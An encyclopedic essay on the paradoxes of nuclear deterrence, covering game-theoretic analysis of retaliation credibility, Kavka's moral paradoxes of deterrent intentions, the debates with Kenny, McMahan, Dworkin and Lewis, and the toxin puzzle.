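# Paradoxes of nuclear deterrence when retaliation becomes pointless

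## Nuclear deterrence and the threat that would be pointless to carry out

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both relied on it during the Cold War, and nuclear-armed states still do. The economist Thomas Schelling did much to found the theory of nuclear deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) described a theory of deterrence as a theory of the skilful non-use of military forces, since the threat succeeds when nobody has to carry it out.

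A country that has suffered a devastating nuclear attack cannot undo it by firing back. If firing back would achieve nothing, and the attacker could see that beforehand, why should the threat of retaliation have deterred the attacker?

### Being able to retaliate and being willing to

A first strike here means a nuclear attack that opens a nuclear war and is large enough to devastate the victim. A second strike is the victim's nuclear retaliation with its surviving forces. In the 1950s, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that American planners were wrong to measure deterrence by counting bombers and missiles, because one obsolete aircraft with one outdated bomb might destroy many modern weapons on the ground. He argued that deterrence depended on the ability to strike back after such an attack.

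In *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lectures, Slantchev (2014) defines first-strike capability as the ability to attack an enemy and eliminate its power to retaliate, and second-strike capability as the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still deliver a devastating one. Forces that an enemy can destroy by surprise make any crisis dangerous, because each side is tempted to shoot first and knows that the other is too. The superpowers escaped this danger by building forces too numerous and too well protected for any single attack to destroy, with missiles in hardened silos, submarines at sea and some bombers in the air. Critics complained that the two arsenals could destroy the world several times over. Slantchev replies that a planner who expects to lose 80% of the force before responding has to build enough for the remaining 20% to retaliate effectively.

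Once both sides had second-strike capability, a nuclear war would ruin both societies, whichever side began it. This condition is called mutual assured destruction (MAD), a phrase that Skeptic's *Mutually Understood Deterrence (MUD)* credits to the strategist Donald Brennan in 1962. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, made assured destruction an official requirement. According to the US Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, McNamara wanted the United States to be unmistakably able to destroy the attacker "as a viable society", and he thought its forces were more than adequate for this even after a surprise Soviet first strike.

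That standard concerns the ability to retaliate. Engineers can estimate how many missiles would survive and how many would reach their targets, but they can't determine from those estimates whether commanders would give the order. In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) stressed that deterrence depends as much on the enemy's belief in one's will to retaliate as on the technical means.

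Before nuclear weapons, a state with an army strong enough to repel an invader had an obvious reason to use it when the invader came. Schell, borrowing a metaphor from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, compares the deterrent effect of such an army to credit backed by cash. The threat of nuclear retaliation lacks that backing, since destroying Moscow would not save New York. As Slantchev explains, nuclear weapons separated a state's ability to punish an enemy from its ability to limit the punishment it suffers itself.

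### The argument in premises

The case against the credibility of a second strike, as Cold War writers came to put it, runs roughly as follows.

1. Retaliation cannot undo the attack. The threat existed to prevent the attack, and it has already failed.
2. Retaliation kills enormous numbers of people who had no say in the decision to attack.
3. Retaliation may leave the defender's own survivors worse off, by provoking further strikes or by adding to the fallout and the damage to the natural world on which they now depend.
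4. A rational defender chooses by looking at what its action will bring about from now on, and so would not retaliate.
5. A rational attacker knows all this in advance, and so need not fear retaliation.

Schell illustrated the first and fourth premises by imagining leaders in underground shelters or airborne command posts who still had their missiles after their country had been destroyed. They could not be firing for national security, since there was no longer a nation to secure. Nor could they claim to be defending other peoples, because a second strike might finish off the human species. Schell thought it an open question whether such leaders would retaliate.

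The third premise troubled presidents as well as critics. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Forces* quotes Richard Nixon asking in 1970 whether a president under nuclear attack should have no option except ordering the mass destruction of enemy civilians, when the slaughter of Americans was certain to follow in reply.

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka developed a separate set of puzzles from the moral side of the second premise. In the argument above, the deaths of innocent people matter only to the extent that the defender minds causing them.

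### The attack and retaliation game

A small game illustrates the problem. The attacker first chooses whether to attack. If it attacks, the defender chooses whether to retaliate, and the game ends.

| What happens | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +10 | −100 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −1000 | −110 |

The payoffs reflect everything each side cares about, including any desire for revenge and any horror at killing civilians. Each side knows the other's payoffs and knows that the other will choose whatever gives it the highest payoff.

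Backward induction means working out the last move first and reasoning back to the start. At the last move, the attack has already happened. The defender gets −100 if it holds back and −110 if it retaliates, so it holds back. The attacker, moving one step earlier, foresees this. It gets 0 if it leaves the defender alone and +10 if it attacks and the defender doesn't retaliate, so it attacks. The defender ends up with −100, although it could have made the attack catastrophic for the attacker.

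The result depends very little on the particular numbers. Raising the attacker's loss from 1000 to a million does not change it, because the attacker never expects to suffer that loss, so bigger bombs do not make the defender's threat more credible. Cutting the defender's extra loss for retaliating from 10 points to 1 does not change it either, since −101 is still worse than −100.

The result changes if retaliation becomes the better option. Suppose revenge were worth 20 points to the defender, so that after an attack it would get −90 by retaliating and −100 by not retaliating. It would then retaliate, and the attacker would get −1000 by attacking and 0 by not attacking, so it would not attack. The vengeful defender gets 0 without having to take revenge, while the level-headed one gets −100.

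Game theorists have a second way of looking at the same game. A strategy is a complete plan that covers every choice a player might face. A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs. With two strategies on each side there are four combinations, with the attacker's payoff first in each cell:

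| | Retaliate if attacked | Do not retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | −1000, −110 | +10, −100 |
| Do not attack | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

"Attack" paired with "do not retaliate" is a Nash equilibrium, because changing plans alone would lower the attacker's payoff from +10 to 0, or the defender's from −100 to −110. "Do not attack" paired with "retaliate if attacked" is also a Nash equilibrium. Attacking would lower the attacker's payoff from 0 to −1000. The defender would gain nothing by giving up its plan, because as long as no attack comes, it never has to carry out the pointless retaliation and gets 0 either way.

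The peaceful outcome that deterrence is meant to secure is therefore among the Nash equilibria, but the German economist Reinhard Selten thought that equilibria of this sort should not count. In 1965, Econlib recounts, he introduced subgame perfection to weed out unreasonable equilibria. In a game like this one, where every move is visible, a subgame is whatever remains to be played from some decision point onwards. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's plan is best in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The defender's choice after an attack is a subgame, and retaliating there loses 10 points, so "retaliate if attacked" cannot be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is "attack" with "do not retaliate", the same answer that backward induction gave.

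To check for a Nash equilibrium, we hold the defender's plan fixed and ask how the attacker would respond, but for subgame perfection we also ask whether the defender would still choose to retaliate once the missiles have landed. Anyone who wants to show that the threat is credible has to explain why the defender would not reconsider, or why it would reconsider and still retaliate.

### Why reputation gives little help

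People often punish at a loss to themselves because others are watching. Perhaps a nuclear power would retaliate for the same reason. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) explores how far that reasoning can go, using a well-known puzzle about an imaginary retailer.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) describes a firm with shops in several identical markets. In each market in turn, one rival decides whether to enter. The firm keeps its monopoly profit if the rival stays out. If the rival enters, the firm can share the market, which earns it less, or start a price war, which earns it even less and leaves the rival worse off than if it had stayed out. The natural advice to the firm is to fight the early entrants to deter the rest.

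Backward induction contradicts that advice. In the last market the firm has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the last rival, knowing this, will enter. Fighting in the second-last market cannot change that outcome, so the firm has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier market. Even a rival that had watched the firm fight every previous entrant would expect it to share. Selten did not think that people would behave this way. He called the disagreement between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning disturbing, and suggested that explaining human strategy would need a theory of limited rationality.

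Milgrom and Roberts found a smaller fix. They assumed that rivals see a small chance that the firm follows a fixed rule of fighting every entrant. Each price war then becomes evidence about the firm's type, and the induction breaks down. A firm that loses money on every fight will now fight early, because the later profits from its reputation outweigh the losses. The value of that reputation depends on how many markets remain and how heavily the firm weighs future profits. As the end approaches, the firm becomes willing to share the market.

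A devastated nuclear power has no future to protect by retaliating. In the attack game, it loses 10 points if it retaliates. If a second attack would take another 100, retaliation would be worthwhile provided it cut the chance of that attack by more than ten percentage points. But a country with little left to destroy cannot lose another 100. Retaliation also destroys the enemy that might have learned not to attack again. Other nuclear states may be watching, and a defender that had come through a smaller attack in working order might well retaliate to deter them, because it would still have a future to protect.

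Reputation can still matter before a war, because a government's conduct in earlier crises may leave its enemies unsure whether it is calculating or vengeful. But this evidence is indirect, since no government has ever had to decide whether to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Slight doubts also have less effect here than in the chain-store game, where fighting early entrants can deter rivals from entering later markets. Here there is only one round, so the attacker's doubt about the defender has to be enough to deter the attack by itself.

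### Threatening to start a nuclear war

Much of the Cold War debate about credibility concerned a different threat, to use nuclear weapons first. The United States reserved the right to do so in Europe rather than let the Soviet Union win a conventional war against American allies. This was believable enough while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, because the Soviets could not retaliate in kind. Slantchev notes that after both sides acquired second-strike capability, carrying out the threat would have led to the destruction of the United States.

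The difficulty in that case is how much the protector could lose. Suppose, for illustration, that losing the ally would set the protector back 30 points and a nuclear war 1000. The protector has a real objective, saving the ally, but it also still has a whole country to lose. A devastated defender, by contrast, would lose only a little more by firing, 10 points in the game above, but has nothing to gain.

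Remedies for one case may therefore do little for the other. Schelling lists several ways for a state to commit itself in advance, such as stretching a "trip wire" across the enemy's path or staking national honour on a public pledge, as with the Formosa Resolution of 1955, in which the US Congress authorised the defence of Taiwan. A pledge of honour binds a government that will have to live with the disgrace of breaking it, but it is harder to see how it would bind leaders who have no country left. Schelling's better-known proposal, the threat of a shared risk that neither side fully controls, was also mainly useful in confrontations short of all-out attack.

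The two cases are easy to confuse. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), the philosopher Anthony Kenny posed a dilemma for governments that threatened to do what they themselves called madness. The enemy must conclude that such a government is mad if the threat seems sincere, or bluffing if it seems insincere. Kenny considers the reply, on behalf of the British government, that perhaps only starting a nuclear war would be madness, and a second strike would not. The attack game shows that this reply needs further argument, because under the game's payoffs a second strike, though a much smaller sacrifice than a first, still achieves nothing.

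### Rational when deterred, irrational when deterring

Strategists recognized this difficulty early. Schelling wrote in 1960 that a threat must be credible to be effective, and that its credibility may depend on how much carrying it out would harm the threatener. He added that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. Deterrence therefore needs a target that weighs consequences. Under mutual deterrence each side is both threatener and target, so each must weigh the consequences of attacking while seeming ready to retaliate regardless of the consequences.

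Some accepted this openly. Schell reports that the nuclear theorist Herman Kahn recommended an appearance of "irrationally inexorable commitment", then decided that pretence was unreliable and that one would have to "really intend to do it". Schell thought the doctrine rested on a logical mistake, because the reason for a second strike "dissolves the moment the first strike arrives". He concluded that deterrence theory gave neither side any reason not to strike first. Officials never admitted that retaliation was senseless, he thought, because the admission would be a kind of unilateral disarmament by words.

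In "The End of the Future", his review of the book in the *London Review of Books*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan granted that a second strike would be pointless but called Schell's conclusion "simply false". Schell had conceded that leaders might retaliate out of revenge, and an attacker has to fear retaliation whatever the motive. This objection seems right, because the argument's fifth premise requires the attacker to be confident that the defender will stay coolly rational to the end, which is hard to be confident about. Other critics deny that retaliation would be pointless, or that it has to be certain in order to deter.

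McMahan's answer concedes that deterrence relies on something other than rational calculation. The political scientist Frank Zagare argues that this reliance makes what he calls classical deterrence theory, the tradition of Schelling and his contemporaries, inconsistent. His *Perfect Deterrence Theory* starts from Chicken, the game many of these theorists used to model nuclear confrontation. Two states each choose to cooperate or defect, and each ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). If both cooperate, the status quo holds and each gets 3. If only one defects, it wins and gets 4, while the other gets 2. If both defect, there is war and each gets 1.

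The Nash equilibria in this game are the two outcomes in which one side wins. War is not an equilibrium, because either side would do better by giving way. Nor is the status quo, because each side could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. To explain decades of peace with this model, a theorist must therefore assume that each state is rational when it is being deterred and irrational when it threatens mutual destruction. Zagare cites the political scientist Christopher Achen, who wrote in 1987 that rational deterrence theory "necessarily assumes that nations are not always self-interestedly rational". Zagare (2023) repeats this charge in *Double Deterrence*, writing that classical theorists allow the same player to make rational and irrational decisions in the same game.

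His alternative, developed with D. Marc Kilgour, applies Selten's test at every decision point and treats credibility as varying from one state to another. Zagare calls a threat capable if carrying it out would hurt the target enough to make the status quo preferable, and credible if carrying it out would be rational. This definition of credibility is narrower than the ordinary one, in which a threat is credible if its target believes it is likely enough to be carried out. In the attack game, the defender's threat is capable, since −1000 is worse than 0, but not credible in Zagare's sense.

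Zagare shows that deterrence can sometimes succeed even when neither side has a credible threat. In one of his games, a challenger chooses whether to make a demand. The defender can then concede or resist, and if it resists, the challenger can back down or hold firm. If war is the worst outcome for both, the challenger would back down at the last step, so the defender can safely resist. The challenger foresees this humiliation, so it makes no demand and the peace holds.

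This escape works because the challenger can still retreat after the defender resists, but a massive missile attack allows no such retreat. If the challenger would rather fight than back down, and the defender would rather concede than fight, then in Zagare's own model the challenger makes its demand, the defender concedes and deterrence fails. Consistency therefore does not remove the paradox. When retaliating is worse for the defender than holding back, and both sides know it, Zagare's theory and backward induction both predict that deterrence will fail. His charge is an objection to anyone who claims to derive a stable peace from two fully rational states playing Chicken. It is a much weaker objection to McMahan, who never said that retaliation would be rational, only that leaders might retaliate anyway.

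## Kavka's three moral paradoxes of deterrence

In the attack game, the defender held back because it would lose another 10 points by retaliating. A much weightier reason may be that retaliation would kill millions of innocent people. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) considered a defender who accepts that retaliating would be wrong but can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. He drew three conclusions, labelled P1, P2 and P3, each of which contradicts a principle about good people and right actions that most people take for granted.

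The moral problem can arise even when retaliation would be rational. Kavka noted in 1987 that for leaders who wanted revenge and cared nothing for foreign civilians, firing back would be an effective way to get what they wanted. The vengeful defender in the attack game, which valued revenge at 20 points, is in that position. Its threat is credible, but carrying it out would still be wrong.

### The special deterrent situation

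Kavka imagines a nuclear power, nation N, which sees the threat of retaliation as its only reliable protection against a rival superpower. N is confident that a sincere threat will work, but fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. N also recognises that it ought not to retaliate if the rival destroyed it in a surprise attack. Retaliation would punish the guilty leaders and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but N accepts that these benefits could not justify the slaughter and fallout it would cause.

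Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one when it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it probably has to form a conditional intention to harm innocent people.
2. That intention would very likely prevent the offence.
3. The offence and the retaliation would both do very great harm, in roughly equal amounts, or the retaliation would do less.
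4. If the offence happened anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

In 1987 Kavka loosened the comparison of harms, requiring only that the harms and probabilities, weighed together, substantially favour having the intention.

Kavka also assumes that when an enormous amount is at stake, such as the lives of a very large number of people, the right act is the most useful one, meaning the one with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. He limits this assumption to cases where the agent is trying to prevent a great harm rather than gain a great benefit, and where people are likely to suffer serious injustice if the agent does anything else. The act must also carry at most a small risk that the agent will do something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing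 the innocent.

This last restriction accommodates absolutists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. They can accept Kavka's assumption because it never requires anyone to kill innocent people and allows only a small risk of coming to do so. Absolutists who also forbid running that risk, or intending such an act, will reject it.

To illustrate the assumption with invented numbers, suppose that the rival has a 20% chance of attacking if the defender does not intend to retaliate, and a 1% chance if the defender does intend to. The attack would kill 100 million people, and retaliation would kill another 100 million. Forming the intention lowers the expected death toll from 20 million (20% of 100 million) to 2 million (1% of 200 million), but the defender then runs a 1% risk of committing a massacre. If 1% counts as a small risk, Kavka's assumption makes it right to form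 the intention.

### P1: forming an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil

According to P1, it can be right to form the intention to do something while knowing that it would be wrong to do it. In a special deterrent situation, for example, retaliating would be wrong by definition, but forming the intention to retaliate is right, given the assumption about enormous harms.

P1 contradicts the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend what one knows would be wrong to do. Kavka thought this so obvious that philosophers rarely bothered to state it, and he offered several reasons for its appeal. We think a man whose murder plan fails only because the victim has a fatal heart attack is as bad as a murderer, and that someone who gives up a wicked plan has corrected a fault. Conditional intentions seem no different. If I intend to kill my neighbour the next time he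 insults me, I deserve no credit if he happens to stay polite.

Kavka replies that the principle ignores what he calls the autonomous effects of intentions. Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, but some also have effects of their own, whether or not anyone acts on them, mainly by changing how other people behave. N's intention keeps the rival from attacking, and this effect outweighs everything else in the intention's moral assessment.

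Deterrent intentions are also unusual in that, when they succeed, they prevent the attack that would lead to acting on them. A murderer forms his intention because he wants his victim dead, whereas N may have no wish to retaliate. It wants to have the intention, and accepts some risk of carrying it out.

### P2: the good agent who cannot form the intention

If P1 is true, a good defender in a special deterrent situation should want to form the intention to retaliate. Kavka argues in P2 that a defender who is both rational and good cannot form that intention.

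Such a defender knows that there would be conclusive moral reasons against retaliating. Anyone who did not treat these as conclusive reasons for himself would not be moral. Anyone who did, but was still disposed to retaliate because other motives were stronger, would not be rational. Could the defender simply grit his teeth and swear to retaliate? Kavka answers that this would only be trying to form the intention. Even if the oath left him disposed to fire, it would not give him a rational intention, because a rational intention to do something has to rest on one's reasons for doing that thing. His reasons all favour having the intention, and none of them favours firing. (Kavka later isolated this difficulty in his toxin puzzle, about a reward for merely intending to drink something unpleasant.)

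A vengeful person, who wants to punish great wrongs however much it harms others, can easily form the intention. P2 therefore contradicts what Kavka calls the Right-Good Principle, that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation. Here virtue, rather than ignorance or weakness, prevents good people from doing the right thing.

Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, accepts that intending to retaliate can be right even when retaliating is wrong, but denies that only a flawed agent could form that intention. He argues that being rational is a disposition, like being fragile. A glass is fragile even if very unusual conditions would change its chemistry and let it survive a fall. In the same way, a woman can be fully rational now even though she would act irrationally if she developed Alzheimer's disease. Kroon argues that the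 failure of deterrence is a similarly remote condition, since the defender does everything she can to avoid it. He also denies that rational people must certify an act as rational before they can intend it, because theories of rational choice require only that people's choices match what the theory recommends.

The comparison with illness is imperfect, because a deterrer plans to retaliate but nobody plans what to do under Alzheimer's. Kroon tries to make the cases more alike by imagining a woman, Smith, who would become psychotic and dangerous if anyone attacked her in a certain way. She refuses a cure because her condition frightens attackers off. Smith seems entirely rational, but Kroon concedes that she does not intend her future rampage. Her case shows only that a rational person can leave a dangerous disposition in place, which is not enough to refute P2.

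### P3: corrupting oneself for a good cause

A good person who cannot form the intention to retaliate might still be able to become someone who can. In P3, Kavka concludes that a rational and good agent may sometimes be right to corrupt himself deliberately, or at least to try.

Kavka starts from the familiar strategic advice that defenders whose threats lack credibility can hand control of the retaliation to someone or something more likely to carry it out. He calls this a retaliation-agent. Strategists had considered two kinds: people known to be eager to punish the offence, and machines programmed to retaliate automatically. Kavka adds a third, one's own future self, altered to be willing to retaliate. A leader with no vengeful deputy and no machine might have to create this third kind. By P2, she cannot do so by an act of will. She would have to put herself through something like a re-education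 programme, hoping to come out caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka compares this to a lazy student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits.

The leader who corrupts herself takes an odd risk, that of becoming someone who kills deliberately. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang takes the same kind of risk. A driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger, by contrast, deliberately risks killing someone by accident.

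P3 contradicts the Virtue Preservation Principle, according to which it is wrong to deliberately lose or reduce one's own virtue. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had argued that a justified sacrifice of moral integrity makes no sense, because someone who makes a justified sacrifice keeps their integrity. Kavka replies that a person can also lose virtue through a process they were right to start.

P3 does not depend entirely on P2. Kavka credits Donald Regan with a simpler argument for P3, in which a villain will kill a great many hostages unless a certain good man corrupts himself. So even if Kroon is right that a good person can form a deterrent intention, P3 still holds in the hostage case.

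A variant, P3\*, concerns someone who is already partly corrupt and has the intention. It would be wrong for such a person to reform, because they would then no longer deter the attack. Kavka suggests that the nuclear powers may be examples. A practical objection to P3 is that attempts at self-corruption would usually fail. P3\* avoids this objection because the corruption has already happened.

Kavka asks what we would think of three people faced with this choice. The first refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, and we suspect him of caring too much about his own purity. The second succeeds in corrupting himself, which makes us wonder how good he was to begin with. The third sincerely tries to corrupt himself but fails because he is too virtuous. Kavka finds that we are inclined to admire the third most.

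### Bluffing as a way out

Deterrence works through the attacker's beliefs, so a well-kept bluff would protect N as well as a sincere threat, without risking a massacre or requiring anyone to become wicked. Kavka accepts that bluffing will usually be promising and that there will therefore be "few actual SDSs" (special deterrent situations).

He gives several reasons why a bluff might fail. The defender may be a poor liar, or a group that has to decide collectively. The attacker may be shrewd and know the defender well. And if strategists such as Kahn were right that the threat has to be sincere, the nuclear balance may be a special deterrent situation after all. Bluffing is also compatible with self-corruption. When the stakes are high enough, a leader might bluff while trying to become someone who means the threat, and keep bluffing if she fails.

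McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, argues that the chain of command also makes bluffing difficult. A president might privately resolve never to fire, but missile crews have to be willing to obey the order, and the armed forces select and train them for that willingness. If everyone in the chain were bluffing, the enemy would soon find out. Politicians in a democracy also could not run for office on a promise to bluff.

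Dworkin (1985) replies in *Nuclear Intentions* that crews under a bluffing leader intend only to obey their superiors, not to retaliate. This is unlikely to reassure Kenny, who held that what is really wrong with deterrence is the readiness of ordinary servicemen to massacre civilians on command. He considered the military profession honourable and found it horrible that this readiness should be the mark of a good serviceman.

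Leaders might instead decide whether to retaliate only if an attack came. Kavka doubts that this would free a nation from moral blame. He proposes that a group intends to do something in a given event if it has the capability, has plans to use it, and would probably carry out those plans. On this account, a country with an undecided president still intends to retaliate if its military would probably fire anyway.

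A government might well prefer to bluff, but bluffing does not resolve the paradoxes. The philosopher David Lewis (1984) pointed out in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* that the paradoxical case is by definition one in which bluffing will not work.

### Is the intention itself wrong?

Kavka later restated P1 as a conflict between three claims: that it would be wrong to retaliate, that it is permissible to form the intention to retaliate because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack, and that it is wrong to intend whatever it would be wrong to do. At least one must be false, although Kavka thought the US Catholic bishops had endorsed all three in their pastoral letter on nuclear weapons. Lee (1985), in *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence*, shows that the same conflict appears if "rational" replaces "right". David Gauthier, who was mainly concerned with rationality, defended retaliating.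 Kenny instead rejects the claim that forming the intention is permissible.

Kenny argues that a conditional intention is acceptable only if the act would be acceptable once the condition was met. We may intend to imprison a man if a court convicts him, because imprisoning convicted men is acceptable. If mass killing of the innocent is wrong in all circumstances, adding "if they attack us" does not make the intention to do it acceptable. Kenny says the same of mere willingness. Even if a government has not decided to retaliate, by keeping the option open it already treats an impermissible act as permissible.

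Kenny also had a practical reason for worrying about states of mind in peacetime. The British war cabinet had time to reconsider its plans during the Second World War, but leaders in a nuclear war would have only minutes, so their existing attitudes would largely determine what they did. He tested defenders of deterrence by asking what they thought they should do if deterrence failed. He considered those who would surrender to be morally on his side, and described anyone who would fire as "a man with murder in his heart".

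Kavka objects that Kenny never explains why an intention that is very likely to prevent its own fulfilment must be wrong merely because success is not certain. He makes a similar complaint about other critics, whose examples leave out what makes deterrent intentions special. James Sterba had described a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. The gunman hopes not to shoot and probably won't have to, but his intention is still plainly wrong. Kavka replies that this gunman is not preventing any great injustice. If you had stolen the money from him, and he needed it back for an emergency operation to save his child's life, Kavka thinks it would no longer be clear that he does wrong by forming the intention.

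Kavka eventually kept the Wrongful Intentions Principle for ordinary cases but exempted intentions whose good autonomous effects outweigh the expected harm of carrying them out. He conceded that a deterrent intention is still an intention to do wrong, and that anyone who has it has a flaw of character, but denied that forming it must therefore be wrong. This concession greatly weakens Kenny's test, because Kavka can agree that the man who would fire has murder in his heart and still hold that the man was right to form the intention.

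### The intention or the risk

McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence, but thought arguments like Kenny's were the wrong reason to oppose it. He asks whether the ban on intending to use nuclear weapons is absolute. If it is not, defenders of deterrence can reply that peace is worth the moral blemish. If it is, running a deterrent that keeps the peace for decades is just as wrong as using the weapons, which McMahan considers absurd. Dworkin answers that two acts can both be impermissible without being equally wrong. For example, firing a pistol loaded with six bullets at a baby is worse than firing one loaded with five, though both are impermissible.

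McMahan's other objection is harder to answer. He imagines two small countries facing the same nuclear enemy. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate if attacked, while Incertia's leaders have deliberately not decided because of moral scruples. The enemy senses this hesitation and is more likely to attack Incertia. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Sinceria has a 1% chance of being attacked and a 90% chance of retaliating if it is, while Incertia's chances are 10% and 30%. Sinceria then has a 0.9% chance of using its weapons, and Incertia has a 3% chance. If only intentions count, Sinceria acts wrongly and Incertia does not, even though Incertia is more likely to commit the massacre.

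McMahan proposes a different principle: other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy that carries that risk. Citizens of a democracy with nuclear weapons risk having millions of people murdered in their name. The principle is not absolute, so it still matters how bad the alternatives are. Kavka also weighs the risk of doing evil against the harm prevented, and under McMahan's principle the two disagree mostly about how much weight that risk should get.

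Dworkin thinks that intentions matter even when the risks are equal, and he uses two imaginary machines to show it. Each can deflect half of all incoming missiles. The "autoretaliator", which he borrows from Kavka, sends them to targets its owner has chosen in advance, in this case enemy cities. The "bounce-back" device can only return missiles to where they came from. If the enemy's launch sites are close to its cities, both machines may endanger the same number of civilians. Dworkin would permit the bounce-back device and forbid the autoretaliator. If the enemy dispersed its population, the autoretaliator's owner would have to re-aim it, because the plan depends on endangering civilians. The owner of the bounce-back device would not have to change anything if the enemy moved its launch sites into the desert.

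Kavka agrees that this reveals a difference in the owners' values, but he doubts that it makes one of them act wrongly. If dynamite is about to explode in your room, he argues, you may throw it out of the window even though it might injure a passer-by. It might be nobler to stay and take the blast, but you are not obliged to, especially if your family is in the room.

The dynamite example does not fully answer Dworkin's point, because throwing the dynamite out saves you whether or not anyone is in the street. Dworkin draws the same distinction using road deaths. We accept cars although they kill people, but he doubts that we would accept an institution that imposed the same risk by aiming at people's deaths. Kavka replies that we accept the private family, although some parents deliberately injure their children. But the benefits of families do not depend on that violence, whereas deterrence,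 as Dworkin describes it, depends on the danger to civilians. McMahan's example of two countries shows that the absence of an intention does not guarantee safety, but not that safety is all that matters.

### The benefactor who is also a fiend

Lewis sided with Kavka on P1 and thought the answer simple. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate actions, so one can be right and the other wrong. Judging the person who does both is harder. If American deterrence were paradoxical, the crews in the missile fields and submarines would have done exactly what was needed to protect their country, but they would also be ready to commit unprecedented massacres purely for revenge. Lewis describes such a person as "benefactor and fiend in one".

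Lewis did not despise vengefulness in itself, which he thought inseparable from loyalty to one's own people. But nuclear vengeance would fall mostly on the wrong targets, people who obeyed the Soviet government out of fear and whom he regarded as victims of the same enemy.

Lewis judged the retaliator to be a strange mixture of good and evil, and thought nothing more needed saying. Only a God who had to send the whole man to Heaven or to Hell would need a single verdict. Similarly, Lewis thought we can give a Nazi who conscientiously does what he believes is his duty some credit for his steadfastness, and detest his idea of duty, without deciding whether he is a good man overall. Deliberate self-corruption is even easier to judge, because the person is first good and then evil. But Lewis thought this case artificial, and found it more likely that people would make less effort to improve themselves,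 which is close to what P3\* recommends.

All this tells an onlooker how to judge the retaliator, but it is less help to a good person deciding whether to become one. Lewis's comparison with a bargain with the Devil shows how strange that decision would be. The Devil offers to save seven souls in return for yours. If you believe that salvation matters more than anything else, accepting is the noblest sacrifice you could make. But in Hell you would lose your pure heart and become a hater of God, as despicable as any other damned soul. Lewis thought that a Christian should refuse to draw any moral from the story, because the Devil has no power to buy or sell salvation, and he dismissed paradoxical nuclear deterrence as equally unreal.

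## Can a rational agent intend to retaliate?

Kavka's good defender could not form the intention to retaliate because retaliating would be wrong. A defender with no scruples may also be unable to form it, because in the attack game retaliating leaves the defender 10 points worse off than holding back, and the defender knows this before any attack. Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, separated the paradox about morality from one about instrumental rationality, which concerns how well an action serves the agent's ends, whatever those ends are. Can an agent sincerely intend to retaliate if it foresees that retaliating will not serve its ends?

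Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, found a version of this problem that involves no weapons, enemies or victims.

### The toxin puzzle

A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire offers you a million dollars, payable in the morning, if, at midnight, you intend to drink the toxin the following afternoon. A brain scanner, which you have every reason to trust, will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink the toxin, and you are then free to change your mind.

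If you plan to take the money and leave the toxin alone, you will fail the scan, because someone who plans at midnight not to drink the toxin does not intend to drink it. Planning to intend it now and change your mind in the morning also fails, because that is at most an intention to intend. A million dollars is worth a day's illness, so perhaps you should resolve to really drink it. But by ten in the morning the money will either be in your account or not, and nothing you do in the afternoon can change that.

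Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests arranging a penalty for not drinking the toxin. You could sign an agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you fail to drink, or hire a hitman to kill you. Either would give you a reason to drink, which would make it easy to intend to. But the contract forbids such arrangements, as well as hiring a hypnotist or making yourself forget the relevant facts. As midnight approaches, you can only grit your teeth and mutter that you will drink the toxin.

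Kavka found this puzzling because people form simple intentions many times a day, and you have an enormous incentive to form this one. You would gladly drink the toxin if drinking it earned the money, so fear of the toxin is not the obstacle.

### Why the money seems out of reach

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument in seven steps, which run roughly as follows.

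1. Whether I have the money tomorrow morning does not depend on what I do tomorrow afternoon.
2. So tomorrow afternoon I will have no good reason to drink the toxin.
3. I will have a substantial reason not to drink it, namely the pain.
4. I know all this tonight.
5. I cannot intend to do what I rightly believe I will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
6. So I cannot form the intention tonight.
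7. So I cannot win the money.

David Gauthier rejected step 2 because he thought it would be rational to drink the toxin. For those who accept step 2, the argument depends mainly on step 5.

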